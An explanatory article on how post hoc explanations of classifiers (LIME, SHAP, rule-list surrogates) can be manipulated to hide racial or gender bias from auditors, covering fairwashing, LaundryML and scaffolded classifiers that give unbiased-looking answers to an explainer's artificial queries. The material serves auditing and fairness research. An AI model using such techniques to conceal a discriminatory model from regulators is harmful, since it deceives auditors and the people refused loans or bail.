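# Manipulated explanations and expert trust in biased models

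## Biased models and the tools that explain them

A post hoc explanation describes a machine-learning model's decisions and is produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. Such explanations matter most when the model is a black box, meaning outsiders cannot see or cannot understand its internal logic. When a bank or court uses such a model, a regulator, customer or outside expert may have to rely on the explanation to judge whether the model is acceptable. Since 2019, several groups of computer scientists have built explanations that hide race or gender discrimination, and one group tested such explanations on law students.

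A judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail before trial, for example, can use a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) to predict whether the defendant is risky. Its inputs, or features, are facts such as age, prior arrests and housing. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) wrote a small classifier of this kind as a set of nested if-then rules. The outer rules split defendants by race. The classifier labels an African American man who pays no rent as risky, but applies no rule about gender to defendants of other races. A lawyer who can read the rules will spot the problem at once, but one who sees only the label "risky" has to rely on whatever explanation comes with it.

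### Sensitive features, proxies and parity

Race and gender are sensitive features here, meaning that the decision is not supposed to depend on them. Sensitive features under US law include race, sex, religion, national origin, age and disability, though *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* notes that the list varies by statute.

Deleting the sensitive column from the data often fails to fix a biased model, because other features carry the same information. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of browsing history. A visit to pinterest.com correlates slightly with being female. That signal is too weak to identify anyone's gender, but a few hundred like it can together identify it rather well. If a developer removes gender from a model that used it, retraining will tend to pick up the same information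 from the remaining features, and the new model can end up computing essentially the same function as the old one. The chapter adds that a small set of features, chosen by hand to be roughly independent of one another, may contain no good substitute. How well the other features can reconstruct a sensitive one therefore depends on the dataset.

A proxy is a permitted feature that wholly or partly reveals a sensitive one. Postcodes are the usual example, but a recent credit case involved college default rates. Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts 2.5 million dollars in a settlement that ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates to 10 July 2025. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's refinancing model until September 2017 used the average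 loan default rate of the college the applicant had attended. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied the allegations. The likely mechanism is that colleges differ both in their default rates and in who attends them. The early model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had picked by hand, so a proxy can arise without a sophisticated learning algorithm.

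To say how unequal a model's decisions are, one needs a measure, and the most common is demographic parity. It requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. With $\hat y=1$ for a favourable decision and $s$ for group membership, the size of the violation is

$$|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)|.$$

If a model recommends release for 70 of 100 white defendants and 50 of 100 Black defendants, the gap between the two rates is 0.2. Another measure is the ratio of the rates, here about 0.71, and some authors connect a minimum ratio of 0.8 with the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law. Parity is still a crude test. The textbook chapter describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from only one of them. The company passes the test, and the carelessly chosen group later acquires a poor track record.

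"Biased" refers to two different faults in this literature. Lakkaraju and Bastani call a model untrustworthy when it uses prohibited features, while Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, look at the parity gap. A model with no race column can have a large gap, as the Earnest allegations suggest, and a model that uses race could in principle have none, for instance if it sets different thresholds for the two groups to equalise the rates. An explanation can therefore mislead about the inputs or about the outcomes.

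### Surrogates and fidelity

One way to explain a black box is to build a simpler model that imitates it, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules. This surrogate is for people to read, not for making decisions. A global surrogate describes the whole black box, which suits someone who must approve the black box before it goes into use. A local surrogate describes the black box's behaviour around a single case, which suits someone reviewing that case.

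The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of cases on which its prediction agrees with the black box's. For a surrogate $c$, a black box $b$ and a set of cases $X$, Aïvodji and colleagues write it as

$$\text{fidelity}(c)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{I}\bigl(c(x)=b(x)\bigr),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not. A surrogate that matches the bail classifier on 97 of 100 defendants has a fidelity of 0.97.

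Fidelity compares only the outputs of the surrogate and the black box. It does not measure whether the surrogate relies on the same features as the black box, a property usually called faithfulness. Lakkaraju and Bastani point out that much work on explanation had assumed that a high-fidelity surrogate would show the black box's biases. Much depends on this assumption in practice, because faithfulness, unlike fidelity, is hard to compute.

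### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME explains one prediction at a time and needs only the model's outputs. Suppose the bail classifier has given a 24-year-old with two prior arrests and no job a high probability of being risky. LIME explains that prediction in five steps.

1. Alter the case. The program generates many copies of the defendant, often thousands, with some features changed: a different age, no prior arrests, a job.
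2. Query the model. It submits every copy to the black box and records the probability that comes back.
3. Weight by closeness. A copy $z$ at distance $D$ from the real case $x$ gets the weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, so that near-copies count for much more than remote ones. The width $\sigma$ fixes how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model. The program picks a handful of features and finds the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error between the linear model's outputs and the black box's.
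5. Read the coefficients. A large positive coefficient on prior arrests means that, near this defendant, more arrests push the prediction towards "risky".

Explanation tools can help people who want to find a model's flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

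LIME can mislead even when no one is manipulating it. The line it fits approximates the model only near the chosen case, so an explanation may omit a feature that matters across the population. The random sampling also adds noise. Slack (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, showed two different LIME explanations of the same instance, one from 200 altered copies and the other from 2,000. These copies may not resemble any real person, and a deployer can exploit this with a scaffolded classifier, a biased model wrapped so that it gives answers that appear unbiased whenever it detects an explainer's artificial inputs.

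### SHAP

SHAP also explains one prediction, but it divides the prediction among the features according to a rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed it. The rule, the Shapley value, answers a question about sharing credit. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, put it in terms of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To find one employee's share, compare the profit with and without her for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences:

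$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

Here $D$ is the full set of players, $S$ ranges over the groups without player $i$, and $v(S)$ is what group $S$ earns. For a model, the players are features. $v(S)$ is then the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take values from a background sample.

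Two features are enough to see it work. Take a bail model with

$$\text{score}=0.6\times\text{race}+0.2\times\text{priors},$$

where both features are 0 or 1. The defendant has a 1 on both, and each feature averages 0.5 in the background sample.

| Features set to the defendant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 |
| Race only | 0.7 |
| Priors only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Adding race raises the score by 0.3 if it comes first (0.4 to 0.7) and by 0.3 if it comes second (0.5 to 0.8), so its attribution is 0.3. The same procedure gives priors an attribution of 0.1. The two attributions add up to 0.4, the difference between this defendant's score of 0.8 and the average of 0.4. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution can be calculated more quickly by multiplying the feature's weight by its value minus its background average.

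SHAP has detected the racist model so far, but its result depends on choices the user makes. If the background sample contains only defendants whose race is coded 1, the background average for race is 1 and race's attribution falls to 0.6 × (1 − 1) = 0, even though the model and the defendant have not changed. Chen and colleagues give a similar example in which all absent features are set to zero. Gender gets an attribution of 0 when the data code men as 0, and −10 when they code men as 1.

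Correlated features raise another difficulty. The version above, which Chen and colleagues call marginal, draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version draws only values consistent with them. If race and priors always coincided in the data, the conditional version would give each feature 0.2, because knowing either would reveal the other. Race would then look no more important than priors, although its weight in the formula is three times as large. The marginal version avoids this problem but does not identify proxies. For a lending model with no race column, even an unmanipulated marginal explanation would list the college default rate and never mention race. It would report the inputs correctly, but a reader who did not know how colleges differ would learn nothing from it about discrimination.

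The number of groups $S$ doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. The popular version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values by weighted regression on a sample of artificial cases, much as LIME does.

### Deployers and auditors

Errors like these are mostly a nuisance when the person who makes the explanation and the person who reads it want the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such situations cooperative. Its examples include debugging and a company that develops a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. When a bank refuses a loan, however, the applicant may want to contest the decision, and the bank would prefer that she could not. The paper concludes that in such adversarial contexts the bank has no incentive to give true insight into its system.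 This seems a little too strong, since a false explanation can itself break the law, but the bank clearly has a motive to avoid giving that insight.

Suppose a deployer runs a model and wants an auditor to approve it. The auditor can submit cases and see the results but can't see inside the model. Either of them may produce the explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues imagine a company that fears an audit, searches for a surrogate that looks fairer than its real model, and presents that to the auditor, a practice they named fairwashing. The company doesn't need to change its real model, because it chooses what the auditor sees. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) studies a case where regulators and customers can query the model and may run the explanation tools themselves, so a dishonest deployer has to tamper with the model.

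The Earnest case shows how an explanation can go wrong without any such technique. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The attorney general's office alleged that Earnest's staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu, that various versions of the menu left out educational variables such as the college default rate, and that when the real reason was missing, staff picked another, so the applicant got a wrong reason. These allegations describe a badly made menu more than a plan to conceal anything.

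Most of the experiments on manipulation use public datasets, and three of them recur:

- COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with race as the sensitive feature.
- Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and the sensitive feature is the white share of the population.
- German Credit holds 1,000 loan applicants, with gender as the sensitive feature.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial risk score. The news organisation ProPublica collected the data, and Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported that the score was right about equally often for Black and white defendants but wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error in the data that inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.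 This error matters for estimating reoffending, but much less for an experiment that tests whether the bias of a model built to use only race can be hidden.

### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about manipulated explanations rests on four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. **Such explanations exist.** A biased model can have an explanation that agrees with it on nearly every case and names no sensitive feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this is possible under stated conditions. Whether real data meet the conditions is an empirical matter.
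2. **A deployer can produce one.** An explanation that exists in theory is no use to a dishonest company that cannot find it, or that would have to wreck its model's predictions to get it.
3. **People trust the model because of it.** The readers must approve a model that they would have rejected had they seen how it works. The law students' verdicts bear on this.
4. **The usual checks miss it.** Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, argue that detection will be difficult in practice, because a manipulated surrogate can go on matching the model on cases it was not built for.

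The fourth looks the most vulnerable. An auditor who can query the model, and who knows the race of the people in a realistic set of cases, can compute the parity gap directly, without using the explanation. A bail model that decides by race alone would fail that test even if its LIME coefficients showed no reliance on race. A model would be much harder to judge if its gap were modest and its deployer had a plausible business reason for it.

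## What makes an explanation misleading

Whether a biased model can have an innocent-looking explanation depends first on what "misleading" means. Lakkaraju and Bastani define it by the explanation's effect on a reader, who sees an explanation $E$ of a black box $B$ and decides whether to trust $B$. Let $O(E)$ equal 1 if she trusts the model and 0 if she doesn't, and let $O^*(B)$ equal 1 if the model deserves trust and 0 if it doesn't. Then $E$ is misleading when

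$$O(E)\neq O^*(B).$$

An explanation is misleading if it leads a regulator to approve a racist bail model or to reject a sound one. The definition does not depend on the deployer's intentions, so a company can mislead people by accident.

### A simplified reader

Lakkaraju and Bastani replace the regulator with a simple rule so that they can prove theorems about when she trusts a model. This simplified regulator has a list of desired features, which she expects the model to use, and a list of prohibited features, which she expects it not to use. She is indifferent to all other features. She trusts the model if the explanation includes the desired features, includes no prohibited ones, and has an error of at most $\epsilon_+$. The error $L(E,B)$ is the share of cases on which the explanation $E$ and the model $B$ disagree. It equals one minus the fidelity, so $\epsilon_+=0.05$ means she requires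 at least 95 percent fidelity. If she can read the model itself, she judges it by the two lists alone.

This reader checks the names of features but not what they reveal, so she would approve a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. She also ignores the direction of an effect, so she would accept a rule that released people because they had been to jail as readily as one that detained them for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani treat her as an approximation of real readers. They call an explanation that fools her "potentially misleading", and they tested real readers separately in the experiment with law students.

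### Perfect fidelity with a different feature

Their first theorem is that an explanation can match the model on every case and still be potentially misleading. A single example proves it. Each case has two numerical features, a desired one $x_1$ and a prohibited one $x_2$. The first follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the second always has the same value as the first. The model and the explanation are

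$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_1\ge 0].$$

The reader would reject $B$ if she saw it, because it uses $x_2$, but she has no objection to $E$, which uses only $x_1$. Since $x_1=x_2$ in every case, the two conditions are always both true or both false, so $L(E,B)=0$ and the fidelity is 100 percent. She therefore ends up trusting $B$ after seeing only $E$.

Suppose all of a town's Black residents, and nobody else, live in its northern postcode. A bank's model refuses loans to Black applicants. The explanation "the model refuses applicants from the northern postcode" matches every decision the model makes in that town.

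In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They found that many attempts to measure faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. One direction of this assumption is useful, because a surrogate that often disagrees with the model can't be following its reasoning. The other direction, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, fails in the two-feature example, at least when "the same predictions" means predictions about the population at hand.

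Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already warned that an explanation could behave almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. She also argued that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, because one that did would be the original model. The theorem shows that this claim is too strong. Two classifiers that agree on every conceivable input are the same function, but $E$ and $B$ agree only on the cases that occur. Given $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, which no real case has, $E$ returns 1 and $B$ returns 0.

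### When the proxy is imperfect

Real proxies are seldom perfect, and the second theorem allows for that. Call a model or an explanation acceptable if it has all the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. The theorem compares four things with the biased model $B$:

- $E$ is the readable explanation that best matches $B$, whether or not it is acceptable.
- $B_+$ is the best acceptable black box. Its disagreement with $B$, the restriction error, is $\epsilon_R=L(B_+,B)$.
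- $E'$ is the readable explanation that best matches $B_+$, again whether or not it is acceptable.
- $E_+$ is the acceptable readable explanation that best matches $B_+$.

The last quantity is the price of leaving the prohibited features out of the explanation of $B_+$:

$$\epsilon_A=L(E_+,B_+)-L(E',B_+)\ge 0.$$

The published paper has these two terms the other way round, which must be a mistake. $E'$ is the best of all readable explanations, including the acceptable ones, so its error can't exceed that of $E_+$, and the printed difference can never be positive. The printed version would subtract the extra error of $E_+$ from the error bound and imply a better fit than may exist.

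The proof uses the triangle inequality. If two classifiers $F$ and $G$ give different answers on a case, a third classifier $H$ must disagree with at least one of them. Averaged over all cases, this gives $L(F,G)\le L(F,H)+L(H,G)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
L(E_+,B)&\le L(E_+,B_+)+\epsilon_R\\
&=L(E',B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\\
&\le L(E,B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\\
&\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A.
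\end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines apply the triangle inequality, the first by way of $B_+$ and the last by way of $B$. The second line is the definition of $\epsilon_A$, and the third holds because $E'$ matches $B_+$ at least as well as $E$ does. (The printed proof takes a different route and fails. It describes $E'$ as maximising the error, and its inequalities put a limit on $L(E,B)$ when the theorem needs one on $L(E_+,B)$. The theorem itself is fine.)

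Suppose the best readable explanation of a biased model disagrees with it on 2 percent of cases, the restriction error is 1 percent and $\epsilon_A$ is half a percent. Then

$$L(E_+,B)\le 0.02+2\times 0.01+0.005=0.045.$$

So some explanation with at least 95.5 percent fidelity names only features the reader likes. A reader who requires 95 percent fidelity will therefore trust the model. The theorem does not guarantee this for a reader who requires 97 percent, although $E_+$ may fit better than the bound requires.

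Lakkaraju and Bastani present $\epsilon_R$ as small when the permitted features can reconstruct the prohibited ones. It can also be small when they can't, because fidelity averages over everyone and a small group can bear all of the disagreement. Suppose a model judges 1,000 defendants, 200 of them Black, and uses race to turn 20 decisions against Black defendants. The same model without the race rule agrees with the original on 980 cases, so $\epsilon_R$ is at most 0.02 even if nothing in the data predicts race. Yet one in ten Black defendants got a worse decision because of race.

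The assumption that $\epsilon_A$ is small seems less secure. It rests on the argument that $B_+$ uses no prohibited feature, so an explanation of $B_+$ shouldn't need one. But $B_+$ may infer gender from several hundred weak signals, as in the browsing-history example. A short list of rules could imitate that model by mentioning gender once, while a list that may not mention gender would need hundreds of conditions, too many to be readable. For the bail data, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that $\epsilon_A$ is small by building an explanation with 98.2 percent fidelity that named neither race nor gender.

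### Misleading explanations and merely bad ones

An explanation can be unfaithful without misleading anyone. For example, a surrogate for the racist bail model might correctly show that the model uses race but get every other rule wrong. A reader would still rightly reject the model because it uses race.

An explanation can mislead by omitting an important feature or by naming an unimportant one. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes between measures that penalise these two errors. A deployer who wants approval for a racist model needs an explanation that omits race. Naming an unimportant feature can get a model condemned for something it doesn't do. Rudin thinks this may have happened to COMPAS, the commercial risk score. Race had a role in the linear model that ProPublica fitted to the scores, but Rudin argues that COMPAS itself may depend on race only through race's correlation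 with age and criminal history. If she is right, readers who concluded that COMPAS used race were misled, though they could still object to its unequal error rates.

Incompleteness is harder to judge, because an incomplete explanation may contain nothing false. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, study models made of if-then rules. They call the explanation of a refusal faithful if it includes every condition of some rule that the applicant meets, even if it adds other conditions. If the model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, then "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" is a faithful explanation for a 19-year-old with an income below 5,000. They deliberately choose the extra conditions so that each explanation reveals as little as possible about a company's secret model.

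Their definition also lets the company give one reason and omit others. Suppose a second rule refuses women who have recently changed jobs, and an applicant meets both rules. An explanation that cites only her income is faithful by this definition but conceals the rule about women. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that other reasons may exist, which is honest but wouldn't help her find them. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, call it cherry-picking when the omission is deliberate. In their example, a bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less, but not that she would have got it if she were a man.

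Martens and colleagues also list unstable explanations, such as two runs of SHAP that pick out different features as important because the random seed changed. This instability can mislead a reader who sees only the run that the deployer prefers, but not one who sees both and concludes that neither is reliable.

Explanations that carry almost no information can also mislead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the range of functions that the model could plausibly be. They prove that SHAP is uninformative in this sense when the model could be any decision tree. A careful reader should not change her verdict because of such an explanation, but the simplified reader would take the absence of race from the list as evidence in the model's favor.

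*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, uses "misleading" differently. It counts an explanation as highly misleading if it makes every predictor guess the model's answer wrongly. An explanation with perfect fidelity can't mislead in that sense, because anyone who follows it will predict every answer correctly. Those correct predictions also make it very effective at hiding a prohibited feature.

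### When the model and the explanation agree on everyone

In the segregated town, the race rule and the postcode rule refuse exactly the same people and so do the same harm. To that extent, it arguably doesn't matter which one the bank uses, and a reader who would reject one and approve the other is paying too much attention to what the features are called. For her purposes, the more serious mistake may be leaving the postcode off her own list of prohibited features.

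But the two rules no longer agree once an applicant moves. A Black applicant who reads the explanation might move south and reapply, and the model would refuse her again. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction for Shapley values. An applicant who wants a different decision needs an explanation of what the model responds to, while a scientist studying how features relate to one another may prefer one that spreads credit among correlated features. The scientist's explanation uses conditional Shapley values, which, according to *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), can credit even a feature with no effect on the model, such as $x_1$ in the two-feature example.

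A model uses a feature, then, if changing that feature alone can change the model's answer. This definition covers combinations of values that may not occur in the current population. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) returns to the two-feature example and considers what happens without the correlation. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ become independent, they have the same sign only half the time, so fidelity drops from 100 percent to 50.

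Fidelity also fell in their tests on real data, where no one was trying to deceive anyone. They built explanations of a neural network using data on bail defendants from one state and tested them on defendants from another. LIME's fidelity fell from 0.79 to 0.64, SHAP's from 0.76 to 0.66, and that of MUSE, a method that produces if-then rules, from 0.75 to 0.59. These figures show that an explanation's fidelity depends on the population it is tested on. They don't prove that the explanations named the wrong features, since any approximation may get worse on unfamiliar cases.

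The same paper proves a result that partly restores the link between fidelity and faithfulness. Suppose the explanation's average error is at most $\epsilon$ even under the worst permitted small shift to each input. Then, if one feature changes on its own by a permitted amount, the resulting changes in the explanation's output and the model's output differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. In the example, raising $x_2$ by 1 and leaving $x_1$ alone changes the model's answer for the 34 percent of cases where $x_2$ was between −1 and 0, but doesn't change the output of an explanation that ignores $x_2$. If shifts of that size are permitted, this explanation, which had seemed perfect, must have a worst-case error of at least 17 percent.

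Some correlations between two features can't break, because the combination of values that would separate them is physically impossible. In such cases, the choice between the features seems to make no practical difference.

### A model that should use sex

Laboratories estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine in the blood. The standard formulas account for the patient's sex because men on average have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. A reader whose fixed list of prohibited features includes sex might have to judge a model of this kind.

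A completely truthful explanation leads her to reject a good model, so it is misleading by Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition. A false explanation that leaves out sex is not misleading, because it leads her to correctly approve the model. This result sounds absurd because her list is faulty. The definition depends on whether she reaches the right verdict, and if her rule for judging models is bad enough, she may need false information to reach it. Faithfulness therefore has to be a separate requirement. The lists also have to come from people who know the field, and a list made for bail decisions can't be reused in medicine.

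### A reader who is wrong

The definition assumes a correct verdict, which someone has to supply. In the bail experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani got this verdict from other participants by showing some of them the model's actual rules and asking whether they trusted the model. Only 9.1 percent did, which the experimenters took as evidence that the model was untrustworthy.

That procedure measures something slightly different from the definition. It compares the verdict people reach from the explanation with the verdict they reach from the model, so it won't detect a mistake they would make either way. For example, readers of the student-loan model that used college default rates might not know that using these rates can penalise Black applicants. If they approve the model both when they see its rules and when they see a faithful explanation, the explanation isn't misleading by this comparison.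 But if the model deserves rejection, the explanation is misleading by the original definition, even though it left nothing out.

The comparison is better for experiments because the experimenter doesn't have to decide what counts as fair before starting. Its weakness is that people must be able to read the model. Law students couldn't usefully judge a neural network by looking at its millions of weights, so Lakkaraju and Bastani built their "black box" from readable rules and hid them from most participants.

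### A claimed limit on every post hoc method

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make a much broader claim than either theorem. They define explanations as fair if, among people with the same task-relevant features, every protected group has the same distribution of explanations. They claim that for any post hoc method that can only submit inputs to a model and observe its outputs, there are two models, one with fair explanations and one with unfair explanations, to which the method assigns identical distributions of explanations. They conclude that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", meaning that no such method can certify that a model applies the same criteria to every group.

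Because the paper defines fairness in terms of the explanations, the proposition would contradict itself if a method gave each person the same explanation under both models. Both sets of explanations would then be fair, or both would be unfair. The proposition avoids this by requiring only that the overall distributions of explanations match, but that makes the result much weaker. Take 100 men and 100 women, and let half of each group have low incomes and the other half large debts. One model's explanations cite income for the people with low incomes and debt for the people with debts. The other's cite income for all the men and debt for all the women. Both produce 100 explanations of each kind, but an auditor who sorted them by sex would notice the difference at once. The claim also cannot hold for every method, because a method that returned the same sentence about every model would always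 count as fair, so no unfair example could exist.

The proof sketch supports a different and more reasonable claim. If a model behaves unfairly on real cases but fairly on the auditor's test queries, a method that sees only its answers to those queries can't distinguish it from a fair model. This is true, but it assumes that the queries miss the real cases, and Slack and colleagues had already used this principle to build scaffolded classifiers in 2020.

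Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example shows the opposite weakness. Treat $B$ and $E$ as two rival models. They give the same answer on every realistic case, so a method that submits only realistic cases must explain them identically and cannot show which one uses the prohibited feature. The models give different answers only on artificial cases, such as $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$. An auditor therefore needs realistic queries to see how the model treats real people and artificial queries to see which features it uses. A model that detects the artificial queries can still mislead her.

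The task is still possible in principle. If a model has a handful of yes-or-no features, the auditor can submit every combination with each value of race and learn for certain whether race ever changes the answer. With 37 such features there are more than 130 billion combinations, so she has to rely on a sample. Popoola and Sheppard also object that nobody can observe the same person with a different race. This makes it hard to work out how race has shaped someone's income or criminal record, but an auditor can still test whether the model responds to the race column by editing the column and submitting the case again.

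## Choosing an explanation that looks fairer than the model

Fairwashing is possible because many surrogates can imitate the same black box about equally well, and some of them treat the groups more equally than others. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues built LaundryML, a program that searches for surrogates that closely match an unfair model but have a smaller parity gap.

### How LaundryML works

LaundryML produces rule lists. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules that a reader follows from the top until one applies, with a default answer if none does. The program needs a group of people and the black box's decision on each of them. Aïvodji and colleagues call these people the suing group, because they imagine them complaining about their decisions and demanding an explanation. Each candidate rule list gets a score, and lower is better:

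$$(1-\beta)\times\text{error}+\beta\times\text{gap}+\lambda K.$$

The error is the share of the suing group on which the list disagrees with the black box, and the gap is the list's own parity gap. $K$ is the number of rules, so $\lambda$ penalises long lists. $\beta$ sets the weight on the gap, and so on looking fair.

Suppose two lists have three rules each, with $\lambda=0.005$. List A has an error of 0.05 and a gap of 0.17, while list B has an error of 0.09 and a gap of 0.06. Without manipulation, $\beta=0$ and the search selects A, which has the lower score (0.065, against 0.105 for B). With $\beta=0.5$, the scores become 0.125 for A and 0.09 for B, so the search selects B, even though it is less accurate.

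After finding the best list, the program bans one of the conditions in it and searches again. It repeats this until it has 50 lists. The company can then choose among them by any standard, including how the rules will sound to a regulator. The formula penalises the gap but not rules that mention race or gender, so LaundryML misleads mainly about the model's outcomes.

### What the 2019 experiments found

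Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on the COMPAS data and on Adult Income, which covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. The task on Adult Income is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and gender is the sensitive feature. The black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The researchers chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the black box's gap.

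| Dataset | Black box's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

They also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's predictions. Gender was the second most influential feature in the Adult Income black box and the least influential in the surrogate. On COMPAS, race ranked fifth in the black box and thirteenth in the surrogate.

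The Adult Income result would serve a dishonest company fairly well, but the COMPAS surrogate disagrees with the model on one defendant in four. Neither would satisfy a reader who requires 95 percent fidelity.

LaundryML can also explain a single decision by taking the person's nearest neighbours (10 percent of the suing group) and searching for a rule list that reproduces the decision and has a small gap among those neighbours. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants who had received unfavourable decisions. With $\beta=0.9$ the program found a list for each person, and on Adult Income every list had a gap of exactly zero.

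This result is less alarming than it sounds because the bar for success is too low. The search gives some weight to disagreement among the neighbours, but the success rate counts only whether the list gets the one person right. A list that refuses everybody would match her refusal and have no gap. Whether anyone would accept such an explanation depends on whether they check it against a second applicant.

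### How large a gap can a surrogate hide?

Fidelity does limit fairwashing, but the limit depends on the size of the groups. The following arithmetic comes from neither of the fairwashing papers. Let $p$ be the smaller group's share of all cases, and let the surrogate disagree with the model on a share $d_1$ of that group and $d_2$ of the larger one. The surrogate's approval rate in each group can differ from the model's by at most $d_1$ and $d_2$, so the gap can shrink by at most $d_1+d_2$. Since $p\le 1-p$,

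$$1-\text{fidelity}=p\,d_1+(1-p)\,d_2\ \ge\ p\,(d_1+d_2),$$

and therefore

$$\text{reduction in the gap}\ \le\ \frac{1-\text{fidelity}}{p}.$$

A surrogate with 95 percent fidelity can hide at most 10 percentage points of the gap when the groups are equal in size, but up to 50 points when the smaller group makes up 10 percent of the cases.

A surrogate can look much fairer than the model it explains and still agree with it on most cases. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from a minority, and its model approves 70 percent of the majority and 20 percent of the minority. A surrogate that copies the model's decisions but changes 50 minority refusals to approvals would approve 70 percent of both groups and match the model on 950 of the 1,000 cases. But it would misreport the model's decision for half the minority applicants, so some auditors would measure fidelity separately for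 each group.

LaundryML fell far short of this limit. It removed 7.2 points of the gap on Adult Income and 9 on COMPAS. Even with groups of equal size, a surrogate free to change any decision could have done that while disagreeing with the model on only 3.6 and 4.5 percent of cases. LaundryML's surrogates disagreed on 9.2 and 25.2 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the rule lists being short, since a few rules can't reproduce a random forest even when fairness plays no part in the search. An auditor who insists on a short explanation therefore makes manipulation harder for the deployer, but also makes honest explanations less accurate.

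### New people and new models

In the 2019 study, the surrogates matched the black box slightly less well on people outside the suing group, so auditors might be able to catch a fairwashed surrogate by testing it on fresh cases. Aïvodji and colleagues examined this possibility in their 2021 study with a more systematic search. For each of 300 maximum values of the apparent gap, they looked for the surrogate with the highest fidelity. The resulting curve shows how much fidelity the company must give up for each reduction in the apparent gap.

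The experiments used COMPAS, a larger version of Adult Income and two banking datasets. One banking dataset covers 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank, and the other covers 29,986 Taiwanese credit-card users. The sensitive feature is age in the first and sex in the second. The surrogates included logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and turn the total into a probability. Surrogates with less than half the black box's unfairness had fidelity above 92 percent on Adult Income, 96 percent on the Portuguese data, 90 percent on the Taiwanese data and 81 percent on COMPAS. These figures held for several kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness.

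Fidelity was only a little lower than for logistic regressions fitted with no limit on the gap, so the weak result on COMPAS seems to come mostly from the surrogate's simplicity rather than the manipulation. The Taiwanese result is weak evidence either way, because the black boxes already had a parity gap of only 2 or 3 points.

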